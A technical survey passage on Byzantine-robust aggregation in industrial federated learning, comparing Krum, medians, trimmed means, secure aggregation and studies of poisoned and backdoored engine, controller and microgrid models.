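| FedAvg | (−1.00, −2.00) | It counts in full |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 1.90) | It counts only as a low value, whatever its size |
| Trimmed mean | (1.00, 1.84) | The server removes it, with the highest honest value of each parameter |
| Geometric median | (1.04, 1.91) | It pulls no harder than any other update |
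| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | The server ignores it, with five of the six honest updates |
| Multi-Krum, $m=2$ | (1.05, 1.95) | The server ignores it, with four of the six honest updates |
| Norm clipping | (0.77, 1.31) | The server shortens it to 2.5 and averages it in |
| FLTrust | (1.00, 1.71) | It gets no weight |

The table can't be used to rank the rules, because this attacker planned for FedAvg. An attacker who knew that the server used Krum or the median would have sent a different update.

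### What the theorems promise

For a single parameter, the median is guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest values if more than half of the values come from honest sites. The same is true of the trimmed mean, because any false value that remains after trimming must have honest values both above and below it.

This protects each parameter separately, but the combined update may still be poor. Suppose three honest sites each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. The median for every parameter is then 0, so the model learns nothing even though nobody has attacked it. The guarantees are therefore useful only if honest sites send fairly similar updates. The bound by Farhadkhani and colleagues in the previous section implies that no aggregation rule can avoid this problem completely.

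Blanchard and colleagues put a number on "similar" for Krum. They assumed that the honest updates are independent random estimates of the same true direction $g$, as they would be if every site drew its records from one common pool. Each site sends the result of a single training step, whereas in FedAvg it may train for longer. Let $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ be the typical distance between an honest update and $g$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Krum then works if $n > 2f+2$ and

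$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} .$$

Under these conditions, the update Krum chooses lies, on average, within a limited angle of $g$, even if it came from a Byzantine site.

For seven sites and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2. The honest updates in the example typically lie about 0.4 from their average, whose length is 2.2. The condition holds because 4.2 × 0.4 = 1.7, which is less than 2.2. Tolerating two Byzantine sites among the seven raises $\eta$ to 7.3. The product is then 2.9, which exceeds 2.2, so the guarantee no longer applies even though seven sites still meet the minimum number required.

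The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on. Near the best model, $g$ shrinks towards zero, but the noise in the sites' updates doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem cautiously. They say that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, but that Byzantine sites may use the noise to steer the model within that region. Larger batches reduce the noise, but a site has to process four times as many records per step to halve it.

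Oddly, $\eta$ increases with the size of the federation. With one Byzantine site, it is 4.2 for five sites, 6.5 for twenty and 14 for a hundred. This may be a weakness of the proof rather than of Krum, since Blanchard and colleagues did not settle whether the guarantee holds with a smaller factor.

The rules also approximate different quantities. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) took the geometric median of the honest updates as the target. No rule can always compute it exactly, because the server doesn't know who is honest, but they proved that Krum's error can be any multiple of the unavoidable error. In their tests with ten participants who held different data, one of them Byzantine, their rules based on the geometric median withstood reversed updates better than known rules based on averages.

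FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority in the same way, because the server compares each site's update with its own reference, not with the other sites' updates. The root set used to compute that reference has to represent the plants' data well, and the server's operator has to judge whether it does.

### How many sites are enough?

Most of these conditions are easy to meet when thousands of phones take part, but an industrial federation can have so few members that the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters, or that no rule that compares sites works.

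With two sites, as at Amberg and Erlangen, the median of each parameter is the average of the two values. A Byzantine plant can set that average to anything, as it can with FedAvg. If the plants disagree, nothing in the updates shows which of them is right. The server could still clip the updates or compare them with a root set.

With three or four sites, the median and the trimmed mean with $f=1$ give the same result, so switching between them has no effect. With three sites, both return the middle value. With four, the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the remaining two, and the median is by convention the average of the same two. The rules first differ at five sites, where the median uses only the middle value and the trimmed mean averages the middle three.

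Krum's condition, $n > 2f+2$, also requires at least five sites to tolerate one Byzantine site, seven for two, and nine for three. Blanchard and colleagues didn't establish whether fewer would be enough. For multi-Krum, the proof needs $n-m > 2f+2$, so with seven sites and one attacker the server can average at most two updates. The proof also holds only for "large enough" $n$, and seven may not be large enough.

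Later papers sometimes state a looser condition for Krum. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effective whenever $f < n/2$, which would allow two attackers among five sites. But each update's score would then use only $5-2-2=1$ neighbour. Two colluding sites could send identical updates, however harmful, and each would score zero, the lowest possible score, so Krum would be certain to pick an update with that score. The formula also varies between papers. Cambus and colleagues use plain distances instead of squared ones and count one more neighbour. An operator who relies on a proof should therefore check that the software implements the rule the proof covers.

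Even a federation that meets the minimum loses information. With six airlines, as in the federation that Landau and colleagues simulated, Krum would use one airline's update per round and discard the other five. The trimmed mean would keep four of the six values for each parameter. If only one airline has seen a certain type of failure, the rule may remove its update as extreme, even though the airlines train together to learn about rare failures from each other.

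### A model can converge and still have a backdoor

The theorems guarantee that the error on the honest sites' data stops falling only where its slope is small, or that the model ends up close to the one honest training would have produced. Honest data don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have the same error on them as one without, and a proof of convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor.

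A backdoor can build up over many rounds despite norm clipping. Suppose the model in the seven-plant example has a third parameter that affects predictions only when the trigger is present. The honest sites have no reason to change it, so they send 0 for it. Site 7 sends (0, 0, 2.5), which is within the clipping limit. The average moves the third parameter by 2.5/7, or about 0.36, each round, so after ten rounds it has moved by about 3.6. Clipping slows the attacker, but the change accumulates because no honest site moves the parameter back between rounds.

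The median and the trimmed mean would stop this attack, since six of the seven values are 0. In a real neural network, though, no single parameter is dedicated to the trigger. Honest updates differ from one another in every parameter, and an attacker can spread the backdoor across many small changes that stay within the range of the honest updates.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that, in an image-recognition test with 20 participants, one malicious participant got a backdoor past norm clipping by adapting to the defence. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and the model still classified 88% of ordinary images correctly. A clipping limit low enough to stop the attack would have made the model much less accurate.

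### Secure aggregation hides the updates

All the rules above assume that the server can see each site's update. Plants may not want that, because an update can reveal the data behind it. In *DP2Guard*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) used a known attack to reconstruct recognisable training images from updates sent under FedAvg. For a plant, these images could show a customer's circuit boards.

*Secure aggregation* prevents this by letting the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) introduced it to federated learning in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. With two sites it works like this. The sites agree on a secret random number $r$. The first adds it to its update, the second subtracts it, and the server adds up what it receives:

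$$(\Delta_1 + r) + (\Delta_2 - r) = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 .$$

If sites 1 and 2 want to send 1.0 and 1.2 and their secret number is 57.3, the server receives 58.3 and −56.1. The server can't learn either site's value from one number alone, but the two add up to the correct total, 2.2. A real protocol uses a fresh random number for every parameter and wraps the arithmetic around at a fixed large number, so that a masked value could be any number in the range. With more sites, each pair agrees on its own mask, and extra steps let the server remove the masks of a site that drops out.

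With only two plants, the method hides each plant's update from the server but not from the other plant. Either plant can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's.

The server can't run the robust rules if it has only the sum of the plants' updates. In the seven-plant example the sum is (−7, −14), which the server would also have received if all seven plants had honestly sent (−1, −2). The median is (1.0, 1.9) in the first case and (−1, −2) in the second, so the server can't work out the median from the sum. Krum and the trimmed mean fail for the same reason. The server can still clip the combined update, as *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* does after its other defences. With a limit of 2.5, however, clipping would leave the poisoned average in this example unchanged, because its length is 2.24.

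Ordinary encryption in transit, which Katulu's customers have, doesn't cause this conflict. It keeps outsiders from reading updates on their way to the server, but the server can decrypt and inspect each one.

### Two servers

One way to restore the checks is to divide each update between two servers that don't cooperate. Han and colleagues designed such a scheme for industrial devices. A site splits its update into two parts that add up to the whole, adds a random mask to one part and subtracts it from the other, and sends one part to each server. Each server subtracts the average of all the parts it has received. The first passes its results to the second, which adds the two halves together. The masks cancel, and the second server is left with

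$$\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta},$$

the difference between each site's update and the average of all of them. This is enough to find outliers. The distance between any two sites' updates is also unchanged, so the server could even run Krum.

The scheme needs little computation because it uses only additions and random numbers. Each site sends twice as much data as with FedAvg, and the running time stayed close to FedAvg's with up to 200 participants. Han and colleagues tested it only on images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. Its privacy is also weaker than they claim. The second server calculates the weight of every site, and once the new model is published, that server also has the weighted average of the updates. It can then solve for $\bar{\Delta}$, add this to each difference, and recover every site's update without help from the first server.

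Other designs reveal less. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), one server holds the masked updates $\Delta_k + r_k$. From the other it receives only a weight $\omega_k$ for each site and the weighted sum of the masks, and it calculates

$$\sum_k \omega_k(\Delta_k + r_k) - \sum_k \omega_k r_k = \sum_k \omega_k \Delta_k .$$

It gets the weighted average without removing the mask from any single update.

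Kasyap and colleagues ran Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. Their servers jointly create a secret random factor and multiply every update by it before comparing them. For Krum, they decrypt only the scaled distances. Scaling all the distances by the same factor doesn't change their order, so the servers can find the lowest score without learning the true distances. Decryption needs every server's cooperation, so a single honest server can protect the updates and stop the process if another server cheats.

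The costs depend heavily on the rule and the number of sites. For a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers, Kasyap and colleagues measured the following amounts of communication, in gigabytes:

| Sites | Size check only | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

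Krum compares every pair of updates, so it needs a lot of computation in a large federation. A federation of ten plants could run any of these rules, at least for a model of this size.

The harder problem may be finding someone to run the second server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company can rarely keep two of its own servers truly separate, and that hosting one elsewhere adds work and risk. In an industrial federation, a trade association or one of the larger operators might run the second server, provided the other members trust it not to collude with the vendor.

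### Proofs of size

A single server can also ask each site to prove that its hidden update isn't too large. The site does this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Armadillo, each site encrypts its update and proves that the update's total length and largest entry are within set limits. The server drops any site whose proof fails and learns only the sum of the remaining updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), sites scale their updates to a standard length and can prove it, so an attacker can choose only the update's direction.

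In Armadillo, the proofs take each site about 1.1 seconds per round for a model with roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with 16,000, using a single thread on a current laptop chip. If the time kept growing in proportion, a million parameters would take about a quarter of an hour per round. Ma and colleagues intend the system for small models and large populations. In their tests, a committee of 512 participants helps with decryption, and ten plants can't supply a committee that large.

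Some size checks need fewer resources, but they require two servers. Kasyap and colleagues compared their two-server system with RoFL, an earlier single-server scheme based on proofs, on a model with 818,000 parameters. RoFL took 4,742 seconds and 11.4 gigabytes, while their system took about one second and 0.016 gigabytes.

In either case, a size check restores only the protection of norm clipping. Ma and colleagues note that a malicious participant can still send any false update within the allowed range. To catch more, SLVR also tests each participant's model on other participants' validation data, inside a joint computation that keeps both the model and the data hidden. A few plants that already have contracts with the same vendor may find it simpler to give up secure aggregation and let the vendor inspect the updates, but they would then have to trust the vendor with whatever those updates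 reveal.

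## What happened in tests when one participant poisoned an industrial model?

Most tests of robust aggregation rules use images of digits, clothes or everyday objects, though researchers have also poisoned shared models trained on oilfield and power-quality data. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, August 2026) gives an unusually full comparison of attacks and rules. It uses C-MAPSS, a public NASA dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail.

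### Four operators and five attacks

Mitra and colleagues divided 200 engines equally among four imaginary operators. At two of them, engines fail only through wear in the high-pressure compressor, while at the other two the fan can wear out as well. The shared model is a small neural network with 30,018 parameters. It uses readings from 17 sensors over the last 30 cycles, where a cycle is roughly one flight, to predict how many cycles the engine has left and whether it will fail within the next 30.

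All four operators took part in each of 50 rounds. In four of the attacks, one of the operators with fan faults was malicious:

- It reversed every "about to fail" label in its own records.
- It trained honestly, then multiplied its update by −10.
- It did the same with −2, which is harder to spot.
- It planted a backdoor, so that an unusual temperature reading makes a failing engine look healthy.

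In the fifth attack, both operators with fan faults multiplied their updates by −10. Reversing the labels and planting the backdoor required only data poisoning.

The server used FedAvg, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or Krum, with Krum set to tolerate one attacker. Mitra and colleagues ran each combination five times with different random seeds and tested the models on another 200 engines. The table gives the root-mean-square error in predicted remaining life, in cycles, which counts large misses more than small ones. The trimmed mean and the median share a column because they give the same result with four sites.

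| Attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean or median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Reversed labels | 28.70 | 21.71 | 23.81 |
| Update × −10 | 84.03 | 25.76 | 23.81 |
| Update × −2 | 73.60 | 25.26 | 23.81 |
| Backdoor | 16.86 | 17.35 | 19.61 |
| Two operators, update × −10 | 84.03 | 84.03 | 23.97 |
| *Attack success rate of the backdoor* | *94.9%* | *49.8%* | *6.4%* |

Multiplying an update by −10 ruined the FedAvg model. Its error was 84.03 in all five runs, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every engine, a failure operators would soon notice.

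The damage from −2 is more surprising, because if all four operators wanted the same change $u$, the average would be $(3u - 2u)/4 = u/4$, small but still in the right direction. However, only one honest operator had engines with fan faults like the attacker's. For those engines, the attacker's −2 outweighs the honest operator's +1, so FedAvg may have trained the model to get them wrong.

### The backdoor hardly changed the error

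With FedAvg, the backdoored model classified almost every failing engine as healthy when the engine's data contained the trigger, an unusual reading. On ordinary data, its error was 16.86 cycles, compared with 16.59 without an attack. The failure warning also looked normal on ordinary data, with an F1 score of 0.891, but the score fell to 0.093 on data with the trigger.

Mitra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the errors of 16.86 and 16.59 cycles. With only five pairs of runs, their test's p-value can't go below 0.0625, so it couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. But the difference of 0.27 cycles is well within the variation between runs, so no operator would raise an alarm over it.

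This is also a problem for defences that judge models by their accuracy. Landau and colleagues designed one for their six airlines. The server sends each airline's model to other airlines, which test it on their own engines and report the error, and more accurate models get more weight. This suits its intended purpose of limiting the damage from noisy sensors, but a backdoored model with a normal error would probably pass, and a malicious airline could report false errors for other airlines' models.

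The trimmed mean and the median cut the backdoor's success rate to about half, with large differences between runs. Krum cut it to 6.4%, and to zero in two of the five runs. Some of that 6.4% may not come from the backdoor, since the rate also counts failing engines that the model would have missed anyway.

### Krum cost as much accuracy as sharing had gained

When nobody attacked, Krum's error was 18.65 cycles, about two more than FedAvg's. Operators who trained alone on their 50 engines had an average error of 17.92 on the same test, so the shared model trained with Krum was on average no better than their own models. This is unsurprising, since Krum discards three of the four updates in each round.

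Krum was also unreliable. Its average error of 23.81 cycles under the simpler attacks came from four runs at around 19 and one at about 41. The median did better than Krum on average against reversed labels.

### Why Krum ignored the enlarged updates

Krum's error was the same whether the attacker multiplied its update by −2 or by −10. A negative multiplier reverses an update's direction, and Krum ranks updates by the squared distances between them, which depend on the updates' size. This rules out the explanation given by Mitra and colleagues, who say the ranking stays the same because Krum's choice depends on geometry, not size, and multiplying an update doesn't change its direction.

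The distances between updates provide a better explanation. With four operators and one expected attacker, Krum compares each update with only its $4-1-2=1$ nearest neighbour. The two updates closest to each other therefore tie for the lowest score, and Krum adopts one of them. Suppose honest updates have a length of about 1 and lie about 0.5 apart. Multiplying the attacker's update by −2 puts it about 3 away from the others, and multiplying it by −10 puts it about 11 away. In both cases the closest pair is honest, so Krum makes the same choice and produces the same model. If the attacker had changed its update only slightly, the update could have stayed close enough to the others for Krum to choose it.

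The same arithmetic explains why Krum still worked when two of the four operators were malicious. Each attacker multiplied its own update by −10. If the attackers' updates were 0.5 apart before multiplication, they were 5 apart afterward, so the two honest operators' updates were still the closest pair. If the attackers had sent identical updates, Krum would have selected one of them. The attackers coordinated only their method, although Mitra and colleagues call the attack coordinated. The result therefore doesn't show that Krum can withstand real collusion by two operators out of four.

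Krum's success against the backdoor may also have depended on which operator was the attacker. The two operators with only compressor faults have simpler data, so their updates may often have been the closest pair. The attacker always had engines with fan faults, so Krum may have rejected the attacker's updates because its engines were different rather than because its records were false.

### Six operators and harder data

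Four operators are also one too few for Krum's guarantee. Mitra and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with six operators. They added a harder dataset too, in which engines fly under six operating conditions instead of one. Backdoor success was as follows:

| Test | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six operators | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
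| Four operators, harder data | 99.9% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

With six operators, the attacker's share of the data fell from a quarter to about a sixth, and the backdoor succeeded less often under every rule. The median now cut its success rate to 11.6% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Krum cut the rate further, but had an error of 18.37 cycles without an attack, compared with 16.36 for the median. A federation of six might reasonably prefer the median if it expects only one attacker.

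With two attackers among the six operators, the trimmed mean again failed completely, with an error of 84.02. It was set to remove a quarter of the values at each end, which rounds down to one value, so one attacker's value could remain. The median did poorly but did not fail completely, with an error of 37.27. Krum's error was 20.56. The attackers again multiplied their own updates, so this test didn't cover identical updates either.

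On the harder data, the trimmed mean and the median gave almost no protection from the backdoor. Krum still reduced it a lot, but its error without an attack was 23.59 cycles, compared with 20.33 for FedAvg. When the attacker reversed its labels, Krum's error was 31.54 cycles, higher than the 28.13 for FedAvg with no defense. Real machines usually run under many conditions, so these results may be the better guide for a plant.

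### Private output layers did not keep the backdoor out

Operators with different engines may want different models, so Mitra and colleagues also tried *personalisation*. The operators share the layers that turn sensor readings into internal signals, but each keeps its own output layers, which turn those signals into predictions. The server never receives the output layers.

Without an attack, personalisation improved accuracy. Mitra and colleagues calculate that it closed about 70% of the gap between models that operators trained alone and a model trained on pooled data. This overstates the gain, because they tested each personalised model only on its own operator's types of fault, but tested the models trained alone on both operators' types. On their own operator's types, the models trained alone had errors of roughly 15 and 18 cycles, averaging 16.5, while the personalised models averaged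 15.0.

The backdoor worked on honest operators' models 63% of the time, about as often as on the attacker's own model, even though the attacker couldn't change the honest operators' private output layers. The attacker had corrupted the shared layers. If these produce the same internal signals for a failing engine with the unusual reading as for a healthy one, an output layer that works correctly will still label the failing engine healthy.

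Mitra and colleagues then used Krum to combine the shared layers and left the output layers private. Backdoor success among honest operators fell to 2.8%. The rate was 4.2% with six operators and 14.7% on the harder data.

The protection again reduced accuracy. Under attack, the personalised models had an average error of 15.79 cycles with no Krum and 17.63 with it. Operators who trained alone had an error of about 16.5 cycles by the same measure, and nobody else could have planted a backdoor in their models. In this test, the best-protected shared model was therefore less accurate than models trained alone. Mitra and colleagues expect a larger network to reduce the loss of accuracy, but they haven't tested one.

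### Choosing the best round

Each run lasted 50 rounds, and Mitra and colleagues kept the model from the round that scored best on the test engines. An operator can't do this because it doesn't know how long its working engines will last, so the reported errors are probably a little too low. Mitra and colleagues argue that the comparisons still hold because they chose the round the same way for every rule.

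That is less certain for the backdoor, which can grow stronger as training continues. With private output layers and no Krum, the backdoor's success rate among honest operators was 14% in the run whose best round was the 11th, and 81% and 100% in the two runs whose best rounds came after the 44th. With Krum, every best round fell between the 14th and the 22nd, so part of the improvement may come from stopping earlier. But stopping earlier can't explain all of it, because a model from round 21 had a rate of 60% without Krum, while a model from round 22 had a rate of 4% with it.

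The engines and their faults are also simulated. Mitra and colleagues haven't checked the trigger against readings from real engines, so it isn't known whether a reading like it would occur in service or whether an attacker could cause one. Their attacker didn't try to disguise its updates to get past Krum, and they don't claim that Krum would stop an attacker that did.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

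The engine model only makes predictions and doesn't control equipment. Nobody appears to have published a test, even a simulated one, in which one participant poisoned a controller shared by process plants such as refineries or chemical works. The closest experiments use simple control problems, simulated robots and simulated power networks.

Some industrial models use *federated reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, receives a reward for good results, and adjusts to get more reward. In the federated version, several participants do this separately and send updates for a shared controller to a server. The shared controller decides which actions the honest participants try next, so poisoning it can also change the data they learn from.

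Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proved that their method tolerates malicious participants as long as they make up less than half of all participants. The server finds the updates that are close to more than half of all updates, and picks the one nearest to the average of these. It then discards every update too far from the one it picked and averages the rest. The server also improves the controller with its own trials, which for a chemical plant would require an accurate simulator.

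According to their theorem, the number of trials each participant needs is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of participants, $\alpha$ is the malicious share, and $\epsilon$ is the error they are willing to accept. Leaving out constant factors, the bracket is 1 for a participant learning alone and 0.22 for ten honest ones. It is 0.26 if one of the ten is malicious and 0.42 if three are. Adding participants shrinks only the first term, so a larger federation with the same malicious share still pays the full cost of the second.

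Fan and colleagues tested the robust method with ten participants, three of them malicious, on three standard problems: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot run. The malicious participants sent random updates, took random actions, or reversed and enlarged their updates. On the robot task, two ordinary methods with plain averaging did worse under these attacks than a single participant working alone. The robust method did about as well as it did with ten honest participants. It lost only a little performance even against attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked.

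*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) describes a later, much more effective attack. It chooses malicious updates that turn the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would have taken without the attack. With nine malicious participants out of 30, the attack cut the reward of Fan and colleagues' method on the pole-balancing problem from 500 to 101.4 when the attacker could see everyone's updates, and to 242.6 when the attacker could see only the malicious participants' updates.

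Fang and colleagues' defence divides the participants into five groups, each of which trains its own controller with a robust rule. The five controllers then vote on every action. This brought the reward back to 500 under the same attack, but the theoretical guarantee is much weaker than that result. If all five controllers agree on an action, three must change their votes to change the result, so the theorem covers at most two malicious participants. The experiment had nine, so the robust rules within the groups must have countered much of the attack.

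The scheme would work poorly for ten plants, because five groups would have only two plants each, too few for any rule that compares updates. Two distillation columns can also differ far more than the participants in either study did. Fan and colleagues assumed that all participants face the same control problem, and Fang and colleagues varied only the rewards, by adding a little random noise.

### Controllers calculated from a shared model

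Control engineers often start with *system identification*, estimating equations for how a machine responds to its controls, and then calculate a controller from those equations. *FedSysID* (2022) showed how honest participants with similar machines can estimate the equations together without sharing their data. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) considers the case where some participants are malicious. Its method groups machines that behave similarly and combines the estimates within each group using a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

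They measure performance by *regret*, the extra cost a machine runs up over time $T$ compared with the best possible controller. For a group with $m$ honest machines, the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{m}} + (\text{sorting error})\,T + \lambda\sqrt{dT} + (\text{heterogeneity})\,T .$$

Here $d$ depends on the number of variables, and $\lambda$ depends on the aggregation rule and the share of machines that are malicious. For the trimmed mean, $\lambda$ is roughly the number of malicious machines divided by the number of honest ones. With one malicious machine and nine honest ones, $\lambda$ is about 0.11, so most of the benefit of sharing remains.

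Real differences between the machines may matter more than the attacker. A machine that learns alone has regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$. When machines learn as a group, the regret bound includes a term for the differences between them, which grows in proportion to $T$. Unless the machines are identical, the guarantee for sharing therefore eventually becomes worse than for learning alone. Sharing is most useful early on, when a new machine has little data.

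Fallah and colleagues tested the method on simulated wheeled robots. With 10%, 20% or 30% of the robots malicious, regret still grew more slowly than time. As a safeguard, a machine switches permanently to a simple controller already known to be stable if its state or its controller goes beyond a set limit. The theory covers only linear systems and needs an honest majority in every group, so a group of three similar pumps could tolerate one malicious pump but not two. An attacker might also create a malicious majority in a small group by lying about which group its machine belongs to. Fallah and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

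### Four simulated microgrids

The test closest to an industrial utility simulated *microgrids*, small local power networks that can run by themselves. Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, modelled four connected microgrids. Each has a controller that can charge batteries, trade power with its neighbours, alter the electrical properties of some lines, or disconnect the whole microgrid. The controllers share their inner layers and keep their output layers private, the same arrangement that let the backdoor through in the engine study.

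To protect the shared layers, the server uses a trimmed mean and gives more weight to microgrids that earn high rewards and detect attacks accurately. Peivand and Nosratabadi report that this protected training from malicious updates. But each microgrid calculates its own reward and accuracy and sends them to the server, so a malicious one could claim excellent results. The guarantee they cite also requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious, so with four microgrids it doesn't cover even a single attacker.

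## Does robust aggregation still work when every plant is different?

Plants train together partly because one of them may have seen a fault that the others haven't. But robust aggregation rules discount whatever only one site reports, because it could be an attack. The conflict is sharpest for rare faults, the ones operators most want to learn about from each other.

Suppose ten plants with equal amounts of data train a shared model in which one parameter matters only for diagnosing a rare bearing fault. Nine plants have never had the fault and send an update of 0 for that parameter. The tenth sends +5. It may have just had several of these faults, which would make its update the most useful one in the round, or an intruder may control it. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases.

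If the tenth plant is honest, the right change is the average of all ten values, 0.5. If it is lying, the right change is the average of the other nine, 0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0 in both cases, so they block a false value but also miss a real fault. FedAvg returns 0.5 in both cases, so it learns the fault whether or not it is real. The server could compromise on 0.25, for example by clipping every value to at most 2.5 before averaging. That would be off by 0.25 in both cases, and any other number would be further off in one of them.

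### The error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem, with a limit much like the one that Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved for data poisoning. If a fraction $\delta$ of the sites is Byzantine, and $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance between an honest site's update and the honest average, then for any training method there are sites for which the remaining error is at least of the order of

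$$\delta\,\zeta^2 .$$

The error is again the squared slope of the honest sites' loss. The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so longer training can't remove it.

In the example, $\zeta^2$ is 2.25 if the tenth plant is honest, and $\delta$ is 0.1, so $\delta\zeta^2$ is 0.225. The compromise of 0.25 has a squared error of 0.0625, about a quarter of $\delta\zeta^2$. If the tenth plant had sent +10, the best compromise would have been off by 0.5 rather than 0.25.

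The theorem assumes a fixed limit on how much honest sites differ, but sites may disagree more while the model is still poor. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the differences grow with the slope of the honest sites' average loss, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$:

$$\text{average squared difference} \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 .$$

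$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, and $B$ covers the disagreement that fades as training approaches it. With $f$ Byzantine sites out of $n$, they proved that a method can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that even then the error in the honest sites' loss can be as large as

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

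where $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss. If $B$ is 0, the method can tolerate anything short of half the sites, which is the usual limit. If $B^2$ is 2, the limit falls to a quarter.

The proof compares two situations that the server cannot tell apart, and a rare fault is a good example. Over many rounds, a plant that has never had the fault sends 0 because its data favor no value of the parameter, not because they favor the current one. Suppose eight of the ten plants are like this. The ninth has had the fault, and its records imply that the parameter should end up at 5. The tenth claims that it has also had the fault and that the parameter should be 0. One of these two plants is lying, and the other eight have no data that could show which. As the eight plants' data come closer to favoring no value at all, $B^2$ approaches 8 and the limit approaches a tenth, so one lying plant among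 ten is enough.

Allouah and colleagues also tested the limit on handwritten digits, giving each of ten honest participants images of only one digit. They added between one and nine attackers, who reversed their updates. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were attackers, even with an extra step designed to handle differences between participants' data.

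Karimireddy and colleagues proved an exception to the first theorem, in which the error can shrink to zero if a single model can fit every honest site's data perfectly and $B$ is small enough. Large neural networks may come close to such a fit. But the exception doesn't help with a fault that only one honest plant has seen. In the example with eight indifferent plants, one model can fit all the honest plants' data, but $B^2$ is about 8, which is too large. The compromises that Siemens reports between its two plants also suggest that one model doesn't fit both perfectly.

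### Losing accuracy without an attacker

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when every site is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues divided handwritten digits among 20 honest participants so that each held different digits, and made each successive digit rarer. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that results like these correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. When they gave all participants similar data, every rule came within about one percentage point of plain averaging.

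*Centred clipping* did as well as the plain average. It measures how far each update is from a reference point, such as the previous combined update, and shortens that distance if it exceeds a limit. An unusual site therefore keeps some influence in every round, but so does a malicious one. The limit also needs tuning.

An attacker can worsen the neglect of unusual sites without sending anything false. In the *mimic* attack, the malicious participants all copy one honest participant's update, which makes that participant look more typical than it is. With five mimics among 25 participants who held different digits, Krum's accuracy was 37.3% and the median's was 64.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%. The server can't filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update.

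Image benchmarks divide the data artificially, but *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets from four to six real hospitals or regions, about the size of an industrial federation. Rules that count every site equally tended to discount whichever one sent the most unusual updates. On heart disease data this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the records, but on the other two datasets the rules tended to discount the larger sites, so a large plant could lose influence over the model too.

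Weighting sites by their number of records creates a different problem, because a weighted median returns the value sent by any site with more than half the weight. In the skin-lesion dataset, one centre held 53.4% of the images, so if that centre is hostile, it controls the model.

Malkani also trained without the hostile site to separate the damage done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the rules that count sites equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of what it sent. An aggregation rule may therefore block a large hostile plant quite well and still leave the others with a much poorer model.

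### Mixing updates before combining them

One fix is to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing*, in which the server randomly puts the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance between the inputs. Without an attacker, bucketing raised the accuracy of the median from 80.4% to 95.6% and that of the geometric median from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, it raised Krum's accuracy to only 53.2%.

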